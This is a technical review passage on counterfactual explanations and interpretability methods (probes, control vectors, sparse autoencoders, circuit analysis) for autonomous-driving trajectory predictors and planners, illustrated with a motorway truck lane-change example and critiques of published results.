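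Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare metres with metres per second. Suppose the engineer divides each change by how much that quantity usually varies, using 0.2 m for drift and 3 m/s for closing speed. The drift alone would have to change by 1.32 units, or the closing speed alone by 1.38, so the two changes are almost the same size. With 0.1 m for drift, changing the closing speed is clearly the smaller change. The result also depends on the formula for combining the changes. If the engineer squares them before adding, and uses 0.2 m for drift again, the smallest change is a mixture that reduces the drift to 0.26 m and the closing speed to 4.0 m/s.

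The explanation also depends on the choice of threshold. If the ego vehicle starts to slow down at a probability of 0.3, it would do so even with the drift completely removed, because the stand-in still gives 0.34. The explanation "it slowed down because the other car was drifting" would then be incomplete.

### Generated driving scenes

When a network works from camera images, the search has to change pixels rather than a single number such as drift. The smallest change that flips a prediction may be a pattern too faint to see. Researchers therefore search through the settings of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, and restricts the changes to a few concepts so that people can follow them. Two of the three researchers work at the car supplier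 Continental, but the method explains image classifiers, not motion predictors.

STEEX and OCTET were designed for driving scenes. Both explain a planner's decisions, such as why the ego vehicle should stop rather than go. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes STEEX as changing the style of a scene while preserving its structure. OCTET treats objects separately and can also change their positions. In the truck scene, a method that keeps every object in place could alter the truck's brake lights or the colour of the road, but it could not show that 26 cm less drift would have flipped the prediction.

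Newer work often removes objects instead of searching for the smallest change. *What Do They See?* uses image editing to erase one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. It then compares the paths that a model called Alpamayo 1 produces for each pair. The paper calls the model a trajectory predictor, but the path is the ego vehicle's own, so the findings concern a planner. Removing one object tests whether that object matters, which is easier to check than a mixture of small changes, but the method misses an object whose effect another object duplicates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses similar image edits to test a planner's internal features.

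Other recent systems generate counterfactuals for different purposes. *CounterScene* (2026) selects one vehicle in a safe recorded scene and changes its path just enough to make the scene dangerous. The change is chosen for its effect on safety, so the result is a test case rather than an explanation of a predictor. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several video-generating models whose developers claim counterfactual abilities, including one from Waymo that replays a recorded drive along another route. These models estimate what the road would have looked like if the ego vehicle had acted differently. An engineer could feed the generated video to a predictor and compare its outputs, but errors in the video would affect the explanation.

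### Unrealistic edits and competing answers

Even the simple edits to the truck scene can make it unrealistic. The network receives a history of positions, so reducing the drift to 0.136 m means rewriting the whole last second of the target's track, including its sideways speed and heading. If the engineer changes only the final position, the target appears to jump sideways, and the jump may affect the prediction.

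The closing speed can fall to 1.9 m/s in two ways. The target could slow down to 25.9 m/s, or the truck could speed up to 28.1 m/s, about 101 km/h, which would be unusual for a heavy truck in Europe. The stand-in gives the same probability for both because it uses only the difference between the speeds. A real network receives the two speeds separately and might respond to one change and not the other. Editing a camera image can also introduce errors, such as leaving the truck's shadow on the road after removing the truck. A generative model keeps the edit closer to real traffic, but it may also make unrequested changes, such as adding brake lights to a car that it moves closer, and these could flip the prediction instead of the intended change.

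Even a search limited to realistic scenes can find several answers. Every combination of drift and closing speed on the line 5d + 8c = 2.6 flips the stand-in's prediction, and several of them are about equally close to the recorded scene. "It would have predicted no lane change with less drift" and "it would have predicted no lane change with a faster truck" are both true. An insurer could quote the first to argue that the other driver's movement triggered the braking, and the other driver's lawyer could quote the second to argue that the system had reacted to a truck. The engineer can report the whole line when there are only two inputs, but a search over 196 inputs that returns one edited scene leaves out the others. A careful engineer would therefore report several different edits and state how they measured distance.

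## Do predictors use the surrounding traffic for the right reasons?

A predictor uses traffic for the right reasons if the vehicles that influence a driver also influence the forecast for that driver's car, and other vehicles do not. In the truck scene, removing the truck should lower the predicted probability below 0.80, while removing a van 80 m behind should not change it. Researchers have run such tests on large sets of recordings since 2021. Most of the recordings come from city streets, and researchers have mostly measured errors in predicted paths rather than lane-change probabilities, so the results apply only indirectly to motorway cut-ins.

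### Neighbours that made no difference

Makansi and colleagues examined Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN, three predictors from 2020. Developers of such models had credited part of the models' accuracy to reasoning about interactions between road users. The researchers scored each neighbour using Shapley values based on forecast error, so a neighbour scores well if including it makes the forecast more accurate. They took the highest neighbour score for each forecast and averaged these over each dataset. The average was close to zero on nuScenes and on two datasets of mostly pedestrians, while the target's own past contributed far more.

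They also added a random road user to each scene, taken from another scene or another time. It cannot have influenced the target, so its score should be about zero if the model is sound. On these datasets, it scored almost the same as the real neighbours. Deleting all the neighbours also had little effect. Trajectron++ had a minADE of 0.49 m on nuScenes both with and without them.

The same kinds of model relied more on neighbours when predicting the movements of players in NBA basketball games. Removing the neighbours raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36%, and that of a variant with a separate connection to each neighbour by 57%. Real players also received much higher scores than random ones. The networks were therefore able to learn interactions, but doing so would have helped them little on the traffic recordings.

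Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models were "unable to reason about interactions" on the traffic datasets, but an average error can't establish that. They acknowledge that interactions are rare and short but can be crucial. If using the neighbours reduced the error by 0.5 m in one scene in 200, perhaps one where a car is closing on a slow truck, the average would fall by only 0.0025 m, which could disappear in rounding.

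### Removing vehicles that people thought irrelevant

None of those datasets recorded which neighbours mattered to the driver. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human judgements to label this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five labellers reviewed each 20-second segment and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that they judged would influence a human driving the ego vehicle. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as "causal" if at least one of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene were causal. These were on average 28 m from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 m for all road users.

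The researchers then deleted the non-causal road users and ran three leading predictors of the time. The labels describe what mattered to the ego vehicle, so the predictors had to forecast its path, although such models are normally used to forecast the paths of other vehicles.

The average error hardly changed. For MultiPath++, minADE rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because the forecast improved in 43% of the scenes and these gains largely cancelled out the losses. Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the size of each change regardless of direction, and got 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the models they tested, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

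Deleting the causal road users instead changed the error by 0.145 m, averaged over the models, while deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 0.131 m. The two figures are close because there were far more non-causal road users to delete. When the researchers deleted equal numbers, deleting the non-causal ones changed the error by only 0.051 m, about a third as much as deleting the causal ones.

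Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have memorised irrelevant details of the training scenes, or that the training data may have included few roads this empty. The networks may also use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though the map is one of their inputs. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. Training the same model on all of the data instead of a tenth of it reduced the relative change from 37% to 25%. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and made the forecasts more accurate.

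*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) criticises both the labels and the deletions. The labellers did not have to mark vehicles that influence the target only indirectly. If the truck is stuck behind a slow car, that car is part of the reason the target wants to overtake, but a labeller would probably mark only the truck. Deleting many vehicles at once can also have a different effect from deleting each on its own. If two cars fill the gap in the left lane, the target can pull out only when both are removed.

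Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians and reran each scene with one person missing to measure that person's true effect on the others. The models' errors about the effect of non-causal people were about ten times smaller than their errors about people who mattered. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because a model that ignored everyone would be right about the non-causal people and wrong about the rest. A more useful finding is that a leading model usually underestimated the true effects, especially when one person affected another through a third, which suggests that the main fault in these simulations was too little use of the people who mattered.

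### Helpful and unhelpful vehicles

For QEANet and four other recent models, Jost and colleagues scored surrounding road users by their effect on the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives the recorded path a high probability. They call a road user a "Super Agent" if its presence lowers this value and a "Confounding Agent" if its presence raises it. They then ran each model with all the surrounding road users, with only the Super Agents, and with none. The table gives the minADE in metres.

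| Model | Recordings | All | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop (pairs of vehicles) | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

The nuScenes figures are for ten proposed paths over six seconds, and the Waymo figures are averaged over several prediction horizons, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

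For QEANet, including all the traffic reduced the error by 0.063 m compared with including none. Leaving out the unhelpful road users reduced it by another 0.092 m. Jost and colleagues conclude that misleading information nearly cancels the benefit of the helpful information, and call this a "critical flaw" in current predictors.

The Waymo results do not fit that conclusion well. Using the surrounding traffic reduced MTR's error by 0.193 m, or 22%, and leaving out the unhelpful road users reduced it by only another 0.005 m. The figures for EDA are similar. BeTop benefits from traffic about as much as MTR does, but unhelpful road users increase its error more. The flaw is clear in the two nuScenes models and barely visible in MTR and EDA. No model in the study ran on both datasets, so the difference could come from the recordings, the models or both.

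The errors in the "helpful only" column are also lower partly because the road users were selected with hindsight. Suppose ten irrelevant vehicles each raise or lower the error by 2 cm at random. On average their effects cancel out, but someone who knows the recorded path can keep the five or so that happened to help and reduce the error by about 10 cm, close to QEANet's gap. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that their selection requires the true path. They also found that unhelpful road users harmed predictions more in new scenes than in training scenes, as one would expect if the network had memorised irrelevant details.

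This advantage makes the MTR result more convincing, since even selection with hindsight improved predictions by only half a centimetre. But to save computation, the researchers left out scenes with more than 24 road users, where misleading road users might do more harm. The figure for no traffic may also exaggerate the benefit of traffic, because the networks were trained on scenes with neighbours and may handle empty roads badly. A network trained without neighbours would be a fairer comparison.

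Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's scores with the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Road users labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and those labelled non-causal were no more likely than chance. They take this to confirm that the model does not prioritise the road users that matter, but their own deletion test is evidence against this. Deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal ones. For EDA the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%.

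Both results can be true if causal road users have a large effect on the forecast but sometimes make it worse. A good predictor should also show a large change when they are deleted. If the recorded driver braked for a cyclist and the cyclist is deleted from the input, a sensible forecast has no braking and so no longer matches the recording.

### Limiting what the network receives

Jost and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a conditional information bottleneck, an extra component that compresses what the network receives about surrounding road users. Training it minimises

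L = −I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂)

I(A; B | C) measures how much A and B reveal about each other once C is known. X₁ is the information about the surrounding road users, X₂ is the target's own track, T is the compressed version of X₁, and Y is the target's future path. The first term rewards T for helping to predict that path, and the second penalises everything T retains, with a weight of β. In the truck scene, the truck's low speed adds something that the target's own track does not contain, so it may be worth keeping. Information about the van behind adds almost nothing, so T should discard it.

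The bottleneck reduced minADE from 1.053 m to 1.042 m for QEANet and, on a fuller set of Waymo scenes, from 0.673 m to 0.664 m for MTR. It made LAformer and BeTop less accurate. QEANet improved by a similar amount when it received no surrounding traffic as input, so the researchers say better use of traffic did not cause the improvement. QEANet's gain of 0.011 m is only about an eighth of the 0.092 m available with hindsight.

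With the bottleneck, MTR was slightly less sensitive to deleting non-causal road users, and the change in error fell from 12.7% to 11.6%. For causal road users, it fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. Jost and colleagues count both as improvements, but it is not obvious that a predictor should respond less when a relevant vehicle disappears. The share of causal road users that helped the forecast did not rise, and the researchers conclude that the bottleneck did not make the model better at telling causal from non-causal road users.

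CRiTIC, the MTR-based model in *Curb Your Attention*, uses a separate network to make that distinction, and a penalty keeps the number of causal links small. During training, random noise replaces information from road users without a link, so the predictor learns to rely on the rest. With 4% of the possible links, deleting the non-causal road users changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR. *Curb Your Attention* presents this 54% improvement as its main result and claims that it comes without a significant loss of accuracy. However, CRiTIC was about 15% less accurate than MTR in that test, with a minADE of 0.389 m compared with 0.339 m. With 20% of the links, deleting the non-causal road users changed CRiTIC's error by 16.0%, and its minADE was 0.362 m. On Waymo's standard benchmark, the two models were about equally accurate.

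As the paper points out, a model that ignored all traffic would get a low sensitivity score, because its predictions would not change at all. It therefore matters whether CRiTIC picks the right road users. Its choices matched the human labels with a score of 0.37, where 1 is perfect and random choices would get roughly 0.13. That is well above chance, but too low to treat its links as a list of the vehicles that mattered.

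CRiTIC's results in unfamiliar places should also be read with care. When the researchers trained the models on some locations and tested them on others, CRiTIC's average error was 0.39 m and MTR's was 0.42 m. In the training locations, CRiTIC's error was 0.19 m and MTR's was 0.14 m. The paper reports that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places is 29% smaller for CRiTIC, but more than half of that reduction comes from CRiTIC doing worse in the familiar ones.

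Rahimi and colleagues also used their simulations to train a predictor so that its internal representation changed more when a more influential person disappeared from the scene. Combined with training on real basketball data, this lowered the average error from 0.562 m to 0.544 m, although the simulated people were pedestrians.

Other researchers try to remove misleading correlations with backdoor adjustment, which estimates the effect of one thing on another while holding a common cause fixed:

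P(change | do(truck)) = Σ_z P(change | truck, z) P(z)

Here z is the common cause, and "do" means that someone puts the truck there. Suppose drivers change lanes in 50% of scenes near exits and 10% elsewhere, whether or not there is a truck ahead. Half of all scenes have a truck, and 80% of those are near exits, compared with 20% of the scenes without one. Drivers then change lanes in 42% of scenes with a truck and 18% of those without, so a network could learn that trucks predict lane changes. The formula weights exits and other places equally in both cases and gives 30% with or without a truck, so the truck has no effect.

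*Beyond Patterns* (2025) combines this adjustment with counterfactual reasoning in a trajectory predictor and claims greater robustness than earlier methods. *CausalVAD* (2026) applies it to a planner, which might otherwise learn to slow down at every intersection because other cars often brake there. The adjustment can only correct for common causes that the designers included. It also changes what training rewards, so engineers still have to test whether the trained network has stopped using the correlation.

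Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor test of whether a predictor uses the surrounding traffic for the right reasons. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports a planner that depended to a limited extent on irrelevant road users. Correcting this barely altered the planned path, so the usual comparison with recorded driving did not reveal the change.

### Explanations after retraining

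Retrained copies of QEANet agreed about as often as expected by chance on which road users helped. Agreement between copies of MTR stayed low even with the bottleneck.

The QEANet comparison counts whether each road user helped or hurt the forecast, but not by how much. Five copies of the model might all benefit greatly from a truck but disagree about a dozen distant cars that change the forecast by a millimetre. The overall count would then look like chance, even though the copies agreed on the most important vehicle. Weighting each road user by the size of its effect would test this explanation. It may not fully account for the result, because even road users labelled as causal helped MTR only slightly more often than chance.

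An engineer could remove the truck from the scene and compare the copies' outputs to see whether the answer to the network question also differs between them. Suppose five copies all give 0.80 in the recorded scene, and then 0.25, 0.40, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.78 without the truck. The explanation "it predicted a lane change because of the truck" is good for the first copy and poor for the last, and the average output without the truck, 0.58, is not close to that of any copy.

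If all five outputs fell sharply without the truck, the recordings and the training method would probably explain why the network depends on the truck. If only one fell, the best available explanation might be that this copy started from different random weights.

A developer therefore has to repeat the tests after every retraining. Crash investigators need the exact weights that were in the car, since a newer version could output the same 0.80 for a different reason. To support a claim about more than one version, engineers can train several copies and report how many pass the same test. The lane-change model of Manzour and colleagues comes with related checks of whether an estimated effect stays stable when part of the data is left out and whether it disappears when a placebo replaces the real variable.

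## What does the network represent inside, and does it use it?

Deleting a truck from the input can show whether the output depends on it, but not what the network computes between input and output. The network might represent the truck as a slower vehicle that the target vehicle will want to pass, or only as something that tends to be present when vehicles move sideways. Researchers try to find out which by reading and editing the network's activations. Much of the recent work studies planners, so it often provides only indirect evidence about how networks predict what other vehicles will do.

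### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the trained network on many scenes, save the activations h from one layer, and label each scene with the fact, such as whether there is a slower vehicle ahead. They then fit

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and p gives a probability for each possible label. The network does not change. If the probe does well on new scenes, the layer contains the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

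In the earlier example, where activations A and B each mix the truck and drift signals, a probe can learn to compute (A + B)/2, which is exactly the truck signal. But suppose the later layers use only (A − B)/2, which is the drift signal. Removing the truck lowers A and B by the same amount, so their difference and the output don't change. The probe can therefore recover the truck signal even though the network doesn't use it to make its prediction.

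Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found something similar in networks that control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Probes could easily read the instruction from the activations. On one set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time with an empty instruction, compared with 99.2% with the real one. On another set, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 98.8% to 12.0%. The researchers conclude that language matters mainly when the scene leaves the task ambiguous, so a network can use a readable fact in some scenes and not in others.

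Probe scores need other checks too. If speed is one of the inputs, a probe that reads speed from the activations may show only that the network has not discarded it. A second probe, trained on the raw inputs, gives a baseline for comparison. If most cars closing on a truck in the recordings are also drifting, a probe for the truck may partly detect the drift. A linear probe can also score low on a fact that the network does represent, because it misses anything that takes more than a weighted sum to extract.

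### Control vectors

A control vector is a direction in the activations that researchers add to see what changes. They collect scenes with opposite properties, such as high and low speed, and subtract the activations of one group from those of the other. They then extract the main direction v of these differences and add it while the network is running:

h′ = h + τv

The number τ sets the strength and sign of the edit. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the later layers respond.

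The response can still be misleading if the two groups of scenes differ in more than one way. In the A and B example, the truck alone adds 1 to both activations, so its direction is (1, 1). If the scenes with trucks also have 0.3 more drift on average, the difference between the groups is (1.3, 0.7). Adding this vector also raises the drift signal by 0.3, so the output of a network that uses only drift would change, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the network uses the truck.

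In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) applied both methods to the predictors Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They sorted vehicles and pedestrians into classes by speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, and trained probes to read these classes from the activations for past motion. For RedMotion on Waymo's recordings, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time. This is unsurprising because the predictors receive past speed and acceleration as inputs.

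The control vectors are more informative. When Taş and Wagner added the speed vector to RedMotion's activations, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to τ. With a refined vector, a τ of −50 cut the predicted speed by roughly 50%. In one scene with a predicted right turn, raising the speed also changed the predicted route to one that fitted the lanes. The later layers were apparently still combining the edited motion with the map.

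They also tested the vector on recordings in which they had halved the traffic's speed by stretching the first half of each recorded future path over the full time. Applying the vector with τ at −50 reduced RedMotion's minADE from 3.271 m to 1.174 m. This is good evidence that the vector controls predicted speed across many scenes. It is weaker evidence that the vector can help the model adapt to cautious drivers, because the researchers knew in advance how much slower the traffic would be. Halving the predicted speeds directly might have worked just as well.

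The vectors overlapped more than their names suggest. The speed and acceleration vectors were 11.5° apart, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means unrelated. The acceleration vector and the one from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" were only 6.8° apart, so making a road user more like a vehicle was nearly the same edit as making it accelerate. Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But a vector named "slower truck ahead" could likewise be mostly drift.

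None of their vectors represents a lane change. The direction classes are "left", "straight", "right" and "stationary", based on how far the road user turns. In the earlier worked example, the car moves sideways at no more than 1.18 m/s. At a forward speed of 30 m/s, it turns by only about 2° before straightening, so this lane change would probably count as "straight".

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and control vectors can only find facts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without such a list. It is a second network that converts the activations h into a list of features s, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

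s = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂s + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations ĥ. In the version that Taş and Wagner use, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations, and the second penalises active features. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Other versions keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

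In the A and B example, suppose most scenes contain a truck or a drift but not both. The autoencoder can then learn one feature that adds to both A and B, and another that adds to A and subtracts from B. The first feature alone can represent a scene with only a truck. This separates the two signals again, without any labels for trucks or drift.

This works less well when two facts usually occur together. If every drifting car in the recordings is behind a truck, and every car behind a truck is drifting, A is always 2 and B is always 0 in those scenes. A single feature that adds 2 to A is enough to reproduce these values, and the penalty is lower than with two active features. The autoencoder would have a feature for "drifting behind a truck" and none for either fact alone. This could easily happen with motorway data, because slow trucks lead to lane changes.

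A person also has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, say that assigning a clear meaning to every feature is generally not feasible. Developers can avoid this step by building named concepts into a network from the start, but that approach has its own problems.

The rebuilt activations are also approximate, and small errors in them can have large effects. In one test by Grant and colleagues, the autoencoder worked on an average over the 50 steps of a robot's planned action and accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the robot's network, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and handling it. In a manoeuvre predictor,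 the missing few per cent could likewise include information about the first centimetres of a car's drift towards another lane.

Taş and Wagner used autoencoders only to refine their control vectors, and the gain was small. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely changes in predicted speed followed τ. R² was 0.969 with the plain speed vector and 0.984 with one refined by an autoencoder of 128 features. It was 0.974 with 512 features and 0.770 with 16.

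### Reading where other vehicles will go

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether three kinds of driving model represent the future positions of other vehicles. Two are planners, one trained by behaviour cloning (copying recorded drivers) and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation with rewards). The third, SMART, is a predictor that forecasts the paths of several vehicles at once. For SMART, the researchers chose one vehicle as the ego vehicle and treated its nearest neighbour as the surrounding vehicle.

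They divided the 100 m by 100 m area around the ego vehicle into 8 × 8 cells. They trained one probe to predict from the activations which cell a vehicle would be in after 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds, and another to predict it from the raw inputs. The table gives the difference between the two probes' F1 scores, in percentage points, for the planners trained on the most scenes.

| Planner | Position read | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
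|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Surrounding vehicle | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | Ego vehicle | 17.0 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Surrounding vehicle | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ego vehicle | 28.9 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 27.7 |

Both planners added much more information about their own vehicle's future position than about other vehicles' positions. The reinforcement-learning planner's activations were slightly worse than its raw inputs for predicting where another vehicle would be at four seconds. The behaviour-cloning planner's probe scored below 10% for surrounding vehicles and above 50% for the ego vehicle. Guessing at random among 64 cells would score under 2%, so the planner represented something about other vehicles, but a linear probe could extract little of it.

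SMART's gain over the raw inputs was similar to the behaviour-cloning planner's at one second, and it stayed stable or rose slightly up to four seconds. This is expected of a network trained to predict other vehicles. The planners' weak results therefore shouldn't be generalised to predictors.

The cells are also too large for this to test lane-change prediction. Each is 12.5 m wide, and a lane change moves a car about 3.75 m sideways, so from about 70% of starting positions the car would stay in the same column of cells. A network could represent a coming cut-in very well without improving its score.

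When the planners were trained on more scenes, their activations favoured vehicles that would be close to the ego vehicle one second later over those that would be far away. But the activations still did not clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away, a distinction that is essential for predicting a cut-in.

### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues next examined simulated episodes in which the two planners crashed. For each cell, they compared the probability w that the probe gave it shortly before the collision with its average a over whole episodes:

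(w − a) / a

If a planner had anticipated the danger, this value should have risen around the other vehicle several seconds before the collision. For the behaviour-cloning planner, it was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before the collision, and became clearly concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning planner showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to use.

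The researchers say that this was too late to avoid the crash. Even braking at 7.6 m/s² for the whole of the last second would reduce a car's speed by only about 27 km/h. But the sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any episode in which a planner represented a dangerous vehicle early and avoided it. The maps therefore cannot show how often planners represent danger early. The researchers did not make these maps for SMART, so the finding about the delay applies only to the planners.

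Another test changed the traffic instead of the activations, removing surrounding vehicles at random from each of 10,000 scenes, sometimes until only the ego vehicle was left. With vehicles removed, both planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. The effect was smaller in planners trained on more data.

Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the planners partly relied on other vehicles spuriously. As with the predictors in *Causal Agents*, the planners may have used traffic to infer where the road went, or their training data may have included too few empty roads. Jeon and colleagues point to the lack of such scenes in the recordings.

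### Editing an internal prediction

To test whether predictions about other vehicles affect planning, Jeon and colleagues edited the activations directly. Each probe has a set of weights w for every cell, and these weights also define a direction in the activations. To make the network represent vehicle o as heading for chosen cells, the researchers added the matching directions to that vehicle's activations g in an early layer:

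g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₛ

S is the set of future times, wₛ is the direction for the chosen cell at time s, and α is the strength of the edit. The network then calculated its later layers from the edited activations, and a second probe read the ego vehicle's planned position from them.

In some scenes, they altered the other vehicle's predicted path, for example to put it in the ego vehicle's way, and checked whether the ego plan adapted. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They started with 100 scenes per model and excluded unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicle. The table shows how often the decoded ego plan changed as intended.

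| Model | Prediction altered | Prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The success rate was between 61% and 64% for all three models, but it varied with the kind of change. The behaviour-cloning planner changed its route in 20 of 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15. When the researchers moved the predicted position of the car in front further ahead, the decoded plan often stayed in the same cell.

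These are changes in a second probe's readings, not in how a car drove. Jeon and colleagues write that corrected predictions reduced collisions "in the internal representations". This matters because the second probe has the same weakness as the first. In the A and B example, an edit that raises both numbers equally would change the reading of a probe for (A + B)/2 but not an output that depends on (A − B)/2. Running the edited planners in the simulator, or comparing SMART's predicted paths before and after the edit, would have shown whether the edits changed the networks' outputs.

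It is also unclear how many of the changes were specific to the intended prediction. For some scenes, the researchers show the result of using a randomly chosen cell instead. In one scene the plan didn't change, and in another it became a zigzag. They give no overall count for random edits, so we can't tell how far 36 of 59 exceeds what random edits of the same size would produce. Still, the edit affected the later layers in all three models, which a probe alone could not have shown.

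### Car-ahead features and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPAD. Both planners score many candidate paths for the ego vehicle and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, including progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights, so the researchers could trace which features affected which part. They found a group of features that were active when a car was ahead of the ego vehicle. These features differed in how they responded to the car's distance, type and colour.

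Their method, circuit analysis, looks for the small set of connections responsible for a particular output. It first estimates the effect of each feature i on output f using a gradient:

αᵢ = (∂f / ∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the feature's value in the scene and z̄ᵢ is its average over the dataset. This estimate is fast but approximate, so the researchers then measured the exact effect of each leading candidate by setting it to its average, rerunning the rest of the network and recording how much the output changed. For example, if the traffic-light output is 0.90 in a recorded scene and 0.84 with one feature at its average, that feature's effect is 0.06. The final circuit keeps a connection only if its effect is a large enough share of the strongest effect on the same output.

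The car-ahead features affected every part of the score. Their effects on progress and collisions make sense, but one feature, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at lights, so a close vehicle ahead is a useful sign of one. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the planner relied partly on this correlation and not only on the light. The same feature might lower the score behind a slow truck on a motorway, where there are no lights.

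The size of this problem is uncertain. The circuit was calculated from the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, where that feature's influence is likely to be unusually large. GTRS also scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance on the test data, so the shortcut did little visible harm there.

They also found that a strongly active feature may not contribute to the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was very active, although the planner went straight. The feature counted against going straight, so listing the most active features would have misrepresented why the planner chose that path.

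iPAD revealed a simpler problem. Removing the image from its rear camera did not change the features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. They suggest that the training data never made the rear view necessary. A planner that ignores the rear view could miss a fast car approaching from behind when it changes lanes itself. Engineers could also have found this without an autoencoder, by removing the camera image and comparing the planned paths.

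### Suppressing features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting features 59, 71 and 177 to zero. They chose 177 because it had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. The table shows the planner's scores before and after this change, with the autoencoder inserted both times. All scores run from 0 to 1.

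| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying within the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |

The overall gain was 0.096, but part of it only made up for the drop caused by inserting the autoencoder. The original GTRS planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524, and the improvement over that was 0.069. The modified planner also made less progress, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe it as more conservative. A planner that simply drove more slowly might achieve some of the same safety gains.

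The autoencoder's size makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers kept the same basic design and tried five combinations of the total number of features and the number active at once.

| Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

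The version with 256 features rebuilt the activations most accurately but did not give the best driving score. The last version scored higher than the original planner even with no features suppressed. The driving score varied by 0.134 across the five versions, more than the gain from suppressing the three features. The researchers chose the 256-feature version partly because its individual features matched the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and route command more closely. Another reasonable choice would have produced a different list of features to name and suppress.

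The paper does not identify what the three suppressed features represent, and it reports no comparison with three features chosen at random. The experiment shows that these features affected the planner's choices, but it doesn't explain why the original planner drove badly, which would require knowing what the features represent.

### Features that match the route

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports that groups of features inside a driving planner very closely match a human concept, the route instruction. The planner receives this instruction to go straight, left or right as an input, along with a front-camera image and four seconds of the ego vehicle's past motion. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the last layer before the planner generates paths, and grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. This produced four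 clusters, two for driving straight and one each for left and right turns. The most active cluster matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes.

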